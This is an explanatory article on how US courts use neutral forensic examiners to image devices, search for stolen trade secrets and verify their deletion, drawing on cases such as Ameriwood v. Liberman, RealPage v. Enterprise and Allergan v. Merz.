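# Neutral forensic examiners and the verified destruction of stolen trade secrets, code and AI models

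## What a neutral forensic examiner does, and under what authority

A neutral forensic examiner is a computer specialist whom a court appoints, or both sides of a lawsuit choose together, to copy and search electronic devices without answering to either side alone. American courts use these examiners mostly in trade secret disputes, where a company wants to recover confidential files from a rival or former employee and wants some proof that no copies remain.

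In a typical case, an engineer at a manufacturer copies several hundred design files and a price list to a USB drive, resigns, and starts work at a competitor the following week. Under US federal law, the files hold trade secrets if they contain business or technical information that the manufacturer took reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it. Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of confidence, or disclosing or using it without consent. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let the owner sue for misappropriation in federal court.

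The manufacturer can ask for damages, but it will often care more about an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge can punish disobedience as contempt. An injunction may forbid the engineer to use the files, and it may also require remediation, which means finding the files on every relevant device, account and system and removing them under a set procedure. The engineer may have copied the USB drive's contents to a laptop, so returning the drive would do little to resolve the dispute.

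### From the device to the evidence

An examiner copies a device before searching it, because starting a computer alters it. The operating system opens files as it loads, which changes the record of when they were last used. Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) describe the usual precaution, a write blocker, in *Digital Investigation Techniques*, their review of the field's scientific basis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. A write blocker sits between the drive and the examiner's computer and blocks any command that would change the drive. The examiner uses it to make a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy of the whole drive that includes deleted material not yet overwritten. Phones, running servers and cloud accounts seldom allow a write blocker. Their contents may change during copying, and the copy is imperfect to that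 extent.

The examiner then computes a hash value for the image, a short number derived from every bit in it. If someone recomputes the hash value months later and gets the same result, the image has almost certainly not changed. The examiner can also use hash values to find files. The manufacturer supplies the hash values of its missing documents, the examiner's software computes one for every file on the engineer's laptop, and any match identifies an identical copy. Renaming a file does not hide it, since the value depends only on the contents.

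Editing the file does hide it. Suppose that a text file contains a single sentence, and that someone changes one letter of the last word. SHA-1, an older hash function, gives these values:

| Contents of the file | SHA-1 hash value |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3 |

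You cannot tell from the second number how similar the two sentences are. NIST, which computes hash codes for known software, explains that changing even one bit of a file produces a completely different code. An engineer who changes one digit in a price list of five thousand entries therefore defeats a hash search for the list, even though almost all of it is still on the laptop.

To catch edited copies, the examiner has to use looser methods: hashes of file fragments, software that looks for approximate matches, or keyword searches for part numbers and project names. Lyle and colleagues note that a keyword search can miss a word in an encrypted file, in a compressed file that the tool fails to expand, or in text stored under a different character encoding. It can also miss a word that is half in bold type, because some formats insert the formatting code in the middle of the word.

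Deleted files often survive for a while because many file systems only mark their space as free for reuse. Until new data fills that space, an examiner can use leftover index entries to find the contents. If those entries are gone, the examiner can search the free space for patterns that typically begin and end a given type of file, a technique called carving. Some Windows systems also take automatic snapshots, which may preserve files the user has since deleted. For remediation, this means that a file the engineer has moved to the trash is not yet destroyed.

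Recovery is much less certain on solid-state drives. The operating system signals which blocks it no longer needs, and the drive may later replace them with zeros, even while it is in the laboratory. Two images of the same drive can therefore have different hash values even though nobody has altered it. A recovered document can also mislead, because it may combine pieces of two files or have belonged to a previous owner of the drive.

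Forensic artifacts are traces that a computer leaves in ordinary use, such as logs of connected USB drives, the times when someone created or opened a file, browsing histories, and records of sent email. An examiner can often use them to work out that a drive was plugged in on a certain evening and that someone opened forty design files in the next ten minutes. But users can delete log entries or set the clock wrong, and the same artifact can mean different things in different versions of an operating system. A file-wiping program may suggest concealment, though some people install one for privacy. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on firm computer science, but warn that an examination may not find all the evidence and that two competent examiners may find different parts of it.

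### Known places, other copies, continued use

Even if the competitor agrees to give everything back, the manufacturer still has to find out whether the material is gone from the places it knows of, whether copies exist elsewhere, and whether the competitor's product still uses what the engineer took.

Imaging, hash matching, keyword search and the recovery of deleted files work fairly well for searching known places. The examiner searches the laptop, deletes what turns up so that it can't be recovered, and searches again. How much the second search proves depends on the hash values and search terms used, and on whether the competitor handed over every device on the list.

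Copies elsewhere are harder to account for, because the examiner has only artifacts to work from. A log can show that someone connected a particular USB drive to the laptop, but the files themselves are on the drive. If the engineer produces the drive, the examiner can image it like any other known location. If the engineer claims to have lost it, the examiner can report that a copy probably existed, but not where it went. Even a clean log can't rule out other copies, since copying files from the USB drive to a third computer leaves no trace on the laptop. A federal judge in Michigan faced this problem in Dazzle Software v. Kinney (2016). The judge refused to order the seizure of the defendants' computers and doubted that taking all of them would give assurance against further misappropriation.

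Continued use of a trade secret may leave no file behind. An engineer may have read a table of tolerances, designed a part to match, and deleted the table. In *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices*, a guide for judges from the research arm of the federal courts, Lau (2017) distinguishes between searching for a trade secret by form and by substance. Searching by form means examining the files, their metadata and the history of USB connections. Searching by substance means reading the contents and comparing them with what the owner lost. Forensic firms know how to search by form, but searching by substance needs someone who understands the technology, perhaps from a university, and Lau observes that the two skills generally overlap little. A forensic examiner working alone is therefore poorly placed to judge whether a product still draws on stolen designs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act,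 a judge also cannot bar a person from taking a job, or set conditions on the job merely because of what that person knows.

### Four sources of authority

No single federal rule creates the role of neutral forensic examiner. Judges draw on several powers to appoint one, and the powers they use affect what the examiner may do.

The most common starting point is Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs injunctions. A judge can order a party to preserve its devices, hand them over for imaging and cooperate in removing files. The party seeking the order must ordinarily show that it is likely to win, that it faces harm money cannot repair, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would not harm the public interest. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order, even without notice to the other side if sworn evidence shows that irreparable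 harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and why the court should not require it. An injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone with notice who acts in concert with them, but not an unrelated person who holds a copy.

Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a special master, who takes on a defined part of the court's work. The judge may do so if the parties consent, or for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. The appointment order must set out the master's duties and the circumstances in which the master may talk to one side alone. The judge can also authorize the master to resolve disputes along the way, such as whether a folder falls within the search, which a technician has no power to do.

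A court-appointed expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has a narrower role, as a witness. The expert must tell the parties of any findings, and either side may depose the expert, call them to testify and cross-examine them. Such an appointment suits a case in which the judge needs a reliable answer to a technical question more than someone to manage the process.

Seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most drastic route. In "extraordinary circumstances" a judge may order federal officers to take property without warning its holder, if necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. The order must provide for the narrowest seizure that achieves this purpose, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. Because the officers may not be able to tell a stolen design from a lawful one, the court may send a technical expert with them. The court keeps whatever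 the officers take and may appoint a special master to examine it. Lau recommends storing all seized electronics in enclosures that block radio signals, since a device may connect to a network even when it appears to be off.

Such orders have remained rare. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Equitable Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2022) found that few applicants had sought one and that courts granted them only where the defendant seemed unlikely to obey an ordinary order. In Blue Star Land Services v. Coleman (2017), for example, the defendants had downloaded thousands of company files to a Dropbox account, deleted emails to conceal their actions and lied about what they were doing. When asked to order a seizure, other judges have instead told the defendant to preserve the evidence or to deliver the devices to the court, a special master or an outside expert.

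### Degrees of neutrality

An expert who examines a defendant's computer under a court order is not always neutral. In Ameriwood v. Liberman, an influential 2006 case, the plaintiff chose the expert who imaged the defendants' machines. The usual arrangements differ roughly as follows, though a judge can vary any of them.

| | Who pays | Who instructs | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's expert | The party that hired the expert | That party's lawyers, within the limits of any court order | That party's lawyers, often after the other side has withheld privileged material |
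| Jointly chosen examiner | Both sides, in agreed shares | Both sides, through a written protocol | Both sides, in the sequence that the protocol lays down |
| Court appointee | One side or both, as the judge directs | The judge, through the appointment order | The judge and both sides, with limits on who may open the underlying files |

Who pays an examiner is a poor test of neutrality. A company that applies for a seizure has to pay the technical expert, yet the Act requires the expert to be unaffiliated with the company. Lau proposes that courts require the applicant to certify that it has no current contractual or financial relationship with the nominee, and to disclose any from the previous two years. The applicant must not reveal the targeted material to the nominee in advance, and a consultant who helped with the company's investigation cannot serve. Even so, the applicant nominates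 the expert and drafts the proposed instructions, and the defendant learns of the choice only when the officers arrive. Both sides therefore start with more reason to trust an examiner they chose jointly.

Judges sometimes combine these arrangements in one case. In Earthbound v. MiTek (2016), a court in Washington State ordered the defendants to surrender devices and account passwords, some to a neutral acceptable to both sides and the rest to the plaintiff's forensic expert. In Precigen v. Zhang (2020), the plaintiffs' consultant received everything, after the defendant had given evasive answers and tried to make forensic review difficult.

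### What the order should contain, and when it should end

The Sedona Conference is a non-profit legal research institute whose trade secrets working group includes lawyers for owners and lawyers for the accused. Its guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the closest thing to an agreed professional standard for these orders.

Under Guideline 4, a party that wants files quarantined or devices inspected immediately must show that the materials probably contain its trade secrets or other property, and that it will probably suffer harm without the order. Suspicion alone does not justify searching files that may include family photographs or the defendant's own trade secrets, particularly when the searcher is an expert paid by the other side. An owner that has evidence that someone took its documents, and asks only for their preservation or return, faces a lower standard and need not identify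 each secret in detail.

Guideline 5 turns to drafting, and recommends that forensic specialists help with it where time permits. An order to return "files containing the plaintiff's trade secrets" gives an examiner very little to work with. The Sedona Conference suggests that the parties and the judge try to settle:

- who the specialist is, or how and by when the parties will choose one, and to whom the specialist answers;
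- which devices, accounts and information the specialist will inspect, by what methods and on what timetable;
- whether the aim is to find exact duplicates, altered versions, or anything on a given subject or from a given source;
- who receives the reports and who may see the files that the search turns up;
- how the specialist will protect personal and unrelated information;
- who pays, up to what limit, and at what point the work ends.

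The meaning of a finding of "nothing left" depends more on the choice of aim than on any other item. An examiner can carry out an order for exact duplicates with hash values in a day or so, but will miss the engineer's edited price list. An order for anything derived from the price list would cover the edited version, but someone would have to read a great many of the competitor's documents to find it.

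A solid-state drive may clear its deleted blocks while the parties negotiate all this. Guideline 6 therefore has the court appoint an expert to image the specified devices and hold the images before the parties argue about the search protocol. The defendant loses little, since nobody reads the images at this stage.

A completed search can also help the defendant. In Free Country v. Drennen (2016), a New York federal court ordered a forensic review and remediation. Once both were finished, the court declined to restrict the defendant's business activities further because the plaintiff had not shown a likelihood of success or irreparable harm.

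The Sedona Conference is much more reserved about supervision after that point. Guideline 23 treats extensive continuing compliance mechanisms as "the exception and not the rule". They burden the court as well as the parties, and a winner's fear that the loser will cheat is still not evidence. In Pyro Spectaculars v. Souza (2012), a California federal court refused to appoint a monitor, a person who checks over time that a party obeys an order. It considered the expense unnecessary because the ordinary exchange of evidence was still under way and could reveal any breach. Periodic signed certifications cost far less, but they depend on the signer's honesty.

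Courts have gone further when the record justified it. In Picker v. Imaging Equipment Services (1995), a Massachusetts federal court found a ten-year campaign of misconduct and appointed a former FBI agent to investigate and report on compliance. The later injunction in Epic v. Tata also provided for monitoring. Under Guideline 24, any such order should state how long the supervision lasts and who pays for it. Some judges charge the defendant, whose conduct made the checking necessary, and others charge the owner, who must then decide how much checking is worth paying for. Often the two sides share the cost.

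Practitioners who work as forensic neutrals argue for a broader role. Garrie (2017), in *The Neutral Corner*, argues that a company can win its lawsuit and still not get back to where it was, because its secrets remain on someone else's systems. Garrie proposes that a neutral help draft the protocol, purge the data, validate the removal and audit the systems afterwards. Garrie (2022), in *To Catch a Trade Secret Thief With Forensic Neutrals*, also argues against using rival experts, saying they complicate the process and can become little more than additional advocates for the side that pays them. Garrie has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as co-founder of the consulting firm Law & Forensics and a paid neutral with JAMS, a private dispute-resolution company, and the 2022 article ran as sponsored content. In the 2017 article, Garrie accepts that not every case needs a neutral, and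 reserves the role mainly for large or highly sensitive collections of data and for technical work such as purging systems and analysing deleted files.

The point about rival experts is reasonable, and the Sedona guidelines leave ample room for independent specialists. Garrie's claim that a neutral can ensure "actual, complete and continuing compliance" is much harder to accept. Impartiality does not help an examiner recover a wiped block or find a USB drive that nobody has produced, and an examiner cannot vouch for compliance after the appointment ends. If two examiners may find different things on the same drive, relying on one also gives up the chance that a second would notice what the first missed.

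The role also fits some stages of a case less well than others. When a plaintiff is gathering proof for a surprise seizure, the defendant does not know about the case and cannot have agreed to an examiner. A specialist whom the plaintiff hires to build the application is therefore the plaintiff's expert, and the Act would keep that person out of the seizure. Garrie nevertheless suggests that a neutral can be critical to a plaintiff at this stage.

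## Imaging a defendant's computers: Ameriwood v. Liberman and later orders

A judge can also have a forensic specialist examine a defendant's computers during discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Normally each side searches its own files, and its lawyers hold back privileged material such as legal advice. This works badly when the defendant has deleted files that an ordinary search will not find, or when the plaintiff has reason to think the defendant is withholding something. Since the late 1990s, American judges in such cases have often had a specialist copy the drives and let the defendant's lawyers read the contents before the plaintiff sees them.

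### From Playboy v. Welles to Ameriwood

An early model came from Playboy Enterprises' suit against Terri Welles, its Playmate of the Year for 1981, for using its trademarks on her website. Welles routinely deleted emails after reading or sending them, and then emptied the trash. Playboy found out after a co-defendant produced two emails that Welles had not produced, and it asked for an image of her hard drive.

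In *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Welles*, a federal magistrate judge in California agreed, on certain conditions (Stiven, 1999). Playboy first had to file an expert's sworn statement that a specialist was as likely as not to recover some of the email, and that copying would not damage the computer. The court would then appoint a specialist as an officer of the court, choosing one both sides had agreed on if possible. Only Welles and her lawyer could be in the room during the copying. The specialist would give the image to the lawyer, who would search it, send Playboy the relevant emails and list any that were privileged. If the specialist could not recover everything, the lawyer had to file the specialist's signed report explaining why.

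Stiven also ruled that Welles would not lose her attorney-client privilege if the specialist happened to see messages to her lawyers. Ordinarily, showing a privileged letter to an outsider can forfeit the right to keep it out of the case. The neutral specialist only made the copy, which Welles's lawyer kept and used to decide what the other side would see.

Three years later, a magistrate judge in Minnesota ordered drives copied at an earlier stage and on less evidence. In *Antioch Co. v. Scrapbook Borders, Inc* (Erickson, 2002), Antioch had sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition. It wanted the drives of two individual defendants, who had no lawyer, copied before formal discovery began. Its expert testified that normal use of a computer constantly overwrites deleted data. According to the K&L Gates case summary *Plaintiff Wins Early Order for Preservation, Expedited Discovery,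 and Forensic Examination*, the court accepted this as reason enough, without evidence that the defendants had deleted anything in particular. Antioch had asked for a neutral expert, but the order let Antioch choose the person. The expert would give one copy of the recovered data to the court and another to the defendants, who would search it when Antioch asked for documents.

In Ameriwood v. Liberman, the court used this procedure in a trade secret case. Ameriwood accused several former employees of forwarding customer information and other secrets to their personal email accounts, then using that material to divert business to a company they had just formed. It asked for every hard drive that three of them had used since May 2005, including drives at home. The defendants replied that they had already disclosed the information, and that copying the drives and recovering deleted data would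 be expensive.

A federal rule that had just taken effect excused a party from producing electronic information that was not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or expense, unless the other side showed good cause. The Missouri federal court accepted the defendants' cost figures but found good cause in a single email, which one of the employees had sent to Samsung, an Ameriwood customer, while still working for Ameriwood. Ameriwood had a copy, and the defendants did not dispute that they had failed to produce theirs. The court reasoned that other emails might still be on the computers, and that the drives might also show where the defendants had sent the files, whether they had copied them to portable media, and whether they had tried to "scrub" the machines (K&L Gates, *Court Orders Mirror Imaging of Defendants' Hard Drives*, 2007). In December 2006 it ordered imaging by an independent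 expert, at Ameriwood's expense.

### Imaging, recovery and disclosure

The Ameriwood order divided the work into three stages: imaging, recovery and disclosure. A Pennsylvania federal court used the same stages a month later in Cenveo v. Slater, another case about former employees accused of diverting business. The two sides there had each wanted to control the search. Cenveo proposed that its own expert search the drives, with a list of privileged documents to steer clear of. The defendants wanted to image and search the drives themselves, without Cenveo's expert watching. The court gave the copying to Cenveo's expert and the reading to the defendants. K&L Gates' *Court Sets Out Imaging, Recovery and Disclosure Protocols* reproduces the terms, which work as follows:

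1. Imaging. The plaintiff's expert signs a confidentiality agreement and copies every computer and portable hard drive that the defendants have held since a given date. The equipment stays on the defendants' premises, and they may have a specialist of their own watch. Within ten days the expert gives both sides a report that lists each machine, with its serial number where possible, and what the expert did with it.
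2. Recovery. The expert extracts all the documents from the images, including deleted ones, and gives them to the defendants in searchable form. Where the information survives, the expert adds when someone created, opened, copied or deleted each file. The plaintiff receives notice of the delivery, but not the files.
3. Disclosure. The defendants have 45 days to read the files. They then send the plaintiff everything that is relevant and not privileged, together with a log of the privileged documents they are withholding.

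The expert holds the images and recovered files until sixty days after the case finally ends. Cenveo's lawyers never search the drives, even though Cenveo chose the expert. The procedure is weakest at the third stage, when the plaintiff again depends on the defendants to decide what is relevant. The plaintiff can ask the judge to rule on a disputed document, but it may not know that a document exists, and the expert has promised to keep the contents confidential. However, the defendants know that the expert holds a full copy, which makes withholding a document riskier.

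In Ameriwood, the parties agreed on search terms to narrow the material. The court approved them in February 2007 but refused Ameriwood's request for a list of the hits, as K&L Gates reported in *Ameriwood Indus., Inc. v. Liberman* (2007). Ameriwood could have learned something about the files from such a list before the defendants' lawyers had screened them. At both sides' request, however, the court let the expert report any use of erasure or defragmentation software, any use of portable storage to open or download files, mass deletions, and large gaps in the contents of the files. An expert can report all of these without disclosing the text of privileged documents.

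These steps only produce evidence. After the disclosure stage, the defendants still have the contested files on their computers, and the expert has another copy in a safe. An owner who wants the files deleted needs a separate order.

### Window Washer, and what wiping proves

The defendants in Ameriwood ran a disk-scrubbing program called Window Washer on the hard drives days before they were due to hand them over, and also deleted files in bulk. In July 2007 the court found that they had acted intentionally and with serious disregard for the judicial process, and that this had prejudiced Ameriwood. It entered a default judgment, so Ameriwood did not have to prove misappropriation at trial and a jury had only to decide the amount of damages. According to K&L Gates' *Ameriwood ind., Inc. v. Liberman*, the court also made the defendants pay the costs, lawyers' fees and expert's fees for the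 sanctions motions and for the imaging and recovery. Ameriwood had originally agreed to pay for the forensic work.

The court could reach this result without knowing what the missing files contained, which an examiner often can't determine. A computer stores a file's index entry, and any logs of its use, separately from its contents. A wiping program overwrites the contents with zeros or random data, but it may miss some of these records. It can also leave traces, such as an installation date, a record of when it last ran, or a stretch of free space filled with one repeated pattern where a well-used drive would normally hold fragments of old files.

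From such traces, the examiner may be able to tell that someone destroyed a file called "prices_final" at ten in the evening, two days before the inspection. The name does not prove that the file held the plaintiff's price list, since anyone can give a file any name. The examiner also cannot compare the file's hash value with that of the real price list, because computing it requires the deleted contents. Those contents are gone unless another copy turns up, in a backup or in the mailbox of someone who received it.

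In Klipsch v. Big Box Store (2014), a New York federal court authorized a more modest forensic investigation after the defendants failed to give their staff proper instructions to preserve documents. According to K&L Gates, the investigation was to examine how likely it was that anyone had destroyed documents, what kind and how many, and whether some might be recoverable.

Routine computer maintenance can look like destruction of evidence if it is done at the wrong time. Defragmenting a drive gathers the scattered pieces of each file into one place, which can overwrite deleted files. In RKI v. Grimes (2001), a manufacturer's trade secret suit in Illinois, the defendants deleted data after the case had begun and repeatedly defragmented their drives before court-ordered inspections, and they offered no testimony to explain it. The court drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing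 evidence would have hurt the defendants, and awarded the manufacturer $100,000 for the use of its secrets and $150,000 in punitive damages, according to K&L Gates' *RKI, Inc. v. Grimes* (2004).

Some defendants say they wiped their drives for private reasons. One ran Evidence Eliminator on three drives and reinstalled the operating system on a fourth before finally producing images of them. He said he wanted to hide an extramarital affair and visits to embarrassing websites. After considering evidence that included a log created by Evidence Eliminator, the court found this explanation contradictory and not credible. He faced a recommended default judgment and had to pay $145,811.75, as K&L Gates reported in *Use of Evidence Eliminator Results in Default Judgment Recommendation*.

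The opposite happened in Yath v. Fairview Clinics (2009), a privacy case in Minnesota. The defendant had wiped a hard drive days before producing it, but the evidence indicated that he or she did so before the subpoena for the computer arrived. K&L Gates noted that the appeal court saw reasonable grounds for suspicion but upheld the trial judge's decision to impose no sanction. The wiping looks much the same in all these cases, but they differ in whether the person knew that a court or an opponent wanted the data. An examiner can help answer that question mainly by establishing when the wiping took place.

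This can hurt an honest defendant. Someone who finds a former employer's files on a laptop and immediately wipes them has done roughly what the owner would eventually ask for, but also destroyed the proof of what the files were and whether anyone opened them. Imaging the laptop first and leaving the image with someone outside the company avoids this problem.

### The missing source code in RealPage v. Enterprise

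In RealPage v. Enterprise Risk Control, a Texas federal court used a neutral forensic examiner to check a sworn claim of deletion. RealPage sold software for vetting the vendors that work for apartment landlords. It had bought the business in 2011 for nearly $24 million from a company founded by Lonnie Derden, who later set up Enterprise to sell a rival product. Tom Bean, a former RealPage employee, wrote the rival product's early code at a separate firm that Derden funded. Enterprise bought the code and hired Bean in July 2013.

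After RealPage sued in September 2016, Enterprise produced its source code from July 2013 onwards and said that nothing earlier existed. But the code contained programmers' comments dated July 2012, October 2012 and April 2013, so earlier versions must have existed. Bean swore that he had moved the code to Enterprise's servers in July 2013 and then removed it from his old computer, because it no longer belonged to him. He also swore that he had looked for remnants and found none, and that he had taken no confidential information from RealPage. This was in effect a deletion certification, a signed statement by the holder of material that it has been destroyed.

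In *RealPage, Inc. et al v. Enterprise Risk Control. LLC et al*, Mazzant (2017) could not order Enterprise to produce code that it did not have. He noted that courts hesitate to allow direct access to an opponent's devices. The party asking must show that the other side has failed in some way in its duty to search and produce, and should show that an examination could recover relevant deleted material. Courts are more willing when someone used the computer to download the trade secrets at issue. Even then, only a qualified expert should have access to the devices, and the expert may not search them without limits.

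Mazzant did not think that Enterprise had behaved egregiously, and had already accepted its explanation that Bean deleted the old code in good faith. He still ordered a narrow examination of the computers and storage devices that Bean had used in July 2013. The examiner was to determine whether the missing source code could be recovered. If it could not, and only then, the examiner could investigate the details of the deletion so that RealPage's lawyers could question Bean about it at trial.

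The schedule was very short, and the examination turned up events on both sides of the order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | Bean moves the code to Enterprise and, by his sworn account, deletes the old copy |
| 23 September 2016 | RealPage sues |
| Later in September 2016 | Bean destroys thousands of files |
| 30 March 2017 | Mazzant orders the examination |
| 3 April 2017 | Bean deletes nearly 1,000 more files |
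| 6 April 2017 | Deadline for giving the images to the examiner, and the date of the examination |
| 12 April 2017 | Deadline for the examiner's report |

Bean had not deleted the code in July 2013. In an opinion that August, Mazzant wrote that nearly 100,000 files had been deleted from Enterprise's code since the lawsuit began. The examiner could identify the files Bean had deleted but could not recover any information about the code in them. Enterprise and Derden withdrew Bean's two sworn statements, and Enterprise fired him. Bean then admitted that he had taken home a thumb drive with "everything" from RealPage in April 2012.

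The examination was therefore useful for catching a lie about deletion but not for recovering the code. It also left open whether Enterprise's current product drew on RealPage's. Enterprise's expert had compared the two programs and found almost no copying. Its head of engineering testified that he had scrapped most of Bean's work, though he had not started from scratch. RealPage had little direct evidence of use. But it could not answer the comparison properly without the early versions, which might have shown its code being rewritten step by step until it looked different. In a 2012 email, Bean had told a programmer to change the names and layouts of database tables "so we aren't just copying what we did the first time."

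Mazzant drew an adverse inference, assuming for the purposes of a preliminary injunction that the 100,000 files would have harmed Enterprise's case. He also found that Derden had probably broken a promise not to compete. Together, these were enough to bar Enterprise from offering its product to managers of single-family or multi-tenant housing until the case ended. Enterprise had fourteen employees and one product, and he let it keep serving customers such as school districts. The inference kept Enterprise from benefiting from the destruction, but because the rule allocates blame for missing evidence, it would also have applied to a product written from scratch.

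The copying arrangements also deserve some criticism. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in *Court Orders Enterprise To Engage In Forensic Imaging And Analysis* (2017), pointed out that Enterprise had seven days to identify the devices, image them, validate the images and deliver them to an examiner whom the parties had presumably not yet hired. The order also required Enterprise to make the images, although RealPage had apparently wanted the examiner to do it, and the firm warned that this could lead to arguments over method. A matching hash value would not have settled such arguments, since it cannot show that the drive was intact before the copying or that Enterprise had handed over every device. The deletions of 3 April happened between the order and the handover. Bean would have had less time if an examiner had collected the machines on the day of the order.

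### The objection that imaging is intrusive

A forensic image copies everything on a drive, including medical letters, family photographs and the browsing history of anyone else in the household. Welles argued in 1999 that copying her drive would invade her privacy, reveal messages she had sent her lawyers, and cost her business money because the computer would be unusable for four to eight hours. Stiven thought the protocol protected her privacy sufficiently and that losing the computer for a few hours at a convenient time would do little harm.

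A Maryland state court examined the point more closely in Quotient v. Toon (2005). Quotient alleged that an employee, Toon, had secretly given a former colleague access to its computer system, and wanted to image Toon's home computer. Toon objected that his wife also used the computer and that there was no evidence he had hidden or destroyed anything. The court agreed that there was no such evidence, and it rejected Quotient's suggestion that a man sued for millions of dollars had a motive to destroy evidence, because the same would be true in every case.

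Toon lost anyway, because using the computer could destroy evidence whatever his intentions. The court separated copying from reading. K&L Gates' *Citing Sedona Principles, State Court Allows Forensic Imaging* lists ten restrictions. The expert could not look at any document while making the copy, and nobody could use the copy afterwards without a further order. Toon, his lawyer and an expert of their choosing could watch. The expert would copy only devices in continuing use, since data on a stored CD is not overwritten. Quotient had to pay for the work and for any damage, and the expert would count as the court's expert for the purpose. The Sedona Conference's later guideline, that an expert should image devices before the parties argue about the search, rests on much the same reasoning.

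Other courts have limited who may hold the image or declined to order one. In one case described on the blog of CloudNine, an electronic discovery company, the court had a neutral expert image the defendants' computers and kept the image in a sealed envelope in the clerk's office until the litigation ended. K&L Gates' *Dorel Juvenile Group, Inc. v. DiMartinis* (2006) reports that in that 2006 case an Indiana federal court refused the plaintiff an exact image of a defendant's personal computer and instead ordered an examination on the terms the defendant had proposed.

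### Recent orders: Trace3 and Recoop

Both concerns, about intrusion and about who makes the image, came up in Trace3 v. Sycomp, a business dispute in California. In August 2023 the judge asked the parties to plan how to collect the individual defendants' devices, image them, and return them with instructions to delete all of Trace3's information. Each side proposed a protocol. In Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order Concerning Protocol for Neutral Forensic Examination* (2023), the judge mostly adopted the defendants' version, which was less intrusive, but made two changes.

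In one change, the judge ruled that Trace3 did not have to rely on existing images, because a neutral forensic examiner acting under the court's authority had not necessarily made them. Trace3 could have the neutral examiner image the same devices again, with the parties splitting the cost as they did the other costs. That way, Trace3 does not have to trust the devices and methods chosen by whoever made the earlier images. The older images may still be worth keeping, because they could contain deleted files that the computers have since overwritten.

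The judge also gave the defendants three calendar days after getting their devices back to swear that they had deleted all of Trace3's confidential information. The neutral would keep the images, and the judge left the parties to discuss whether, how and when anyone would search them.

Under this order, an image records what was on a laptop before the deletion. It could help Trace3 show that a defendant had possessed a certain file, or had missed one when deciding what counted as confidential. Showing that the defendant later deleted the file would require examining the laptop again, which the order did not provide for. Trace3 therefore had a much better record than RealPage had started with, but it still depended on the defendants' oath for the deletion itself.

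Companies now keep more of their records in cloud accounts, and their staff use the same phones for work and private life. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman of the federal court in Manhattan faced both issues in Recoop v. Outliers, a trade secret case in which the defendant sought the forensic collection. Outliers and Daniel Freed, who had brought related claims of his own, asked that the plaintiff, Recoop, be made to preserve its business records immediately. According to eDiscovery Today, a blog on electronic evidence, Liman ordered Recoop to stop deleting or altering records, including through automatic purges, and told the parties to confer on a neutral vendor to copy them.

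The vendor may copy company servers, cloud storage, email and accounting systems, along with devices and accounts that Recoop issued or administered. On personal devices and accounts, it may copy only clearly identified company material, such as a Recoop email account or a folder labelled for Recoop. Liman ruled out "wholesale imaging of purely personal data". The vendor must compute hash values, log everyone who handles the data, encrypt it, and report its sources, methods, file counts and errors. It then holds the data in escrow. In later proceedings, the court will decide what Recoop must hand over.

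Collecting selected folders is far less intrusive than copying a whole phone or laptop, and it may well be enough to preserve known business records. But it gives an examiner much less evidence if someone has hidden or destroyed files. A copy of a labelled folder does not include the free space where deleted documents may survive, or the system records of connected USB drives. It would probably also miss a customer list that an employee had moved into a folder of holiday photographs.

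## Orders to find and erase files: Allergan v. Merz and Arthur J. Gallagher v. Skriptchenko

An examiner can image a drive before anyone argues about its contents, but can't erase files until someone has decided which ones to erase. Cundiff, Elkon and colleagues warn in *Getting the Remedy Just Right* (2017) that plaintiffs sometimes ask the court to have an expert remove all "trade secrets" from a defendant's devices before it is clear what the secrets are. The Sedona Conference notes that courts often list the secrets in a sealed attachment, so that an order can be specific without making them public.

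### Merz's own search, and the court's order

Allergan makes Botox, the anti-wrinkle injection. In 2010 two related companies, Merz Aesthetics and Merz Pharmaceuticals, hired seven of Allergan's sales staff while preparing to sell a competing product, Xeomin. Allergan sued that August. At an early hearing, Merz's lawyer told the judge that the company had never seen Allergan's confidential information and did not want it.

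Merz hired a forensics firm to search its systems but kept control of the search. According to *Computer Forensics Fill in Wrinkles in Botox Trade Secrets Dispute*, by the law firm Littler, Merz wrote the search terms without consulting the forensics firm and left out the word "Allergan". It did not search the computers of the four former Allergan employees at Merz Aesthetics, or any portable drives belonging to the 50 people it thought might have Allergan's information. The search still produced thousands of hits, but Merz and its lawyers took these to review, and the forensics firm never analysed them. The court found the searches inadequate.

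Allergan's own forensic work showed how much Merz could have missed. Departing employees had emailed themselves documents, including a list of nearly 24,000 physician customers with sales volumes and targets. One employee had backed up more than 700 Allergan files to a two-terabyte drive. At her exit interview, she gave Allergan a smaller drive and did not mention the large one.

Nearly a year after the first hearing, and hours before the final pretrial conference, Merz's lawyers delivered a box containing a hard drive, a CD and paper records. Two more packages followed. Merz then argued that it had returned everything and that Allergan no longer needed an injunction. Judge Andrew Guilford ruled that Merz had to prove this and had not done so, according to Courthouse News. The late deliveries probably hurt Merz more than they helped, since each one showed that the previous assurance had been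 wrong.

Merz then offered to find and permanently remove the files itself with forensic tools, but Allergan wanted a third party to do it, according to Sacopulos (2012), a lawyer writing for a plastic surgery magazine. On 9 March 2012 Guilford ordered Merz to remove Allergan's secrets from its computers and files and to set up a compliance programme. The Sedona Conference cites this injunction as an example of courts bringing in independent forensic specialists to direct the removal of documents, which suggests that Allergan got the third party it wanted.

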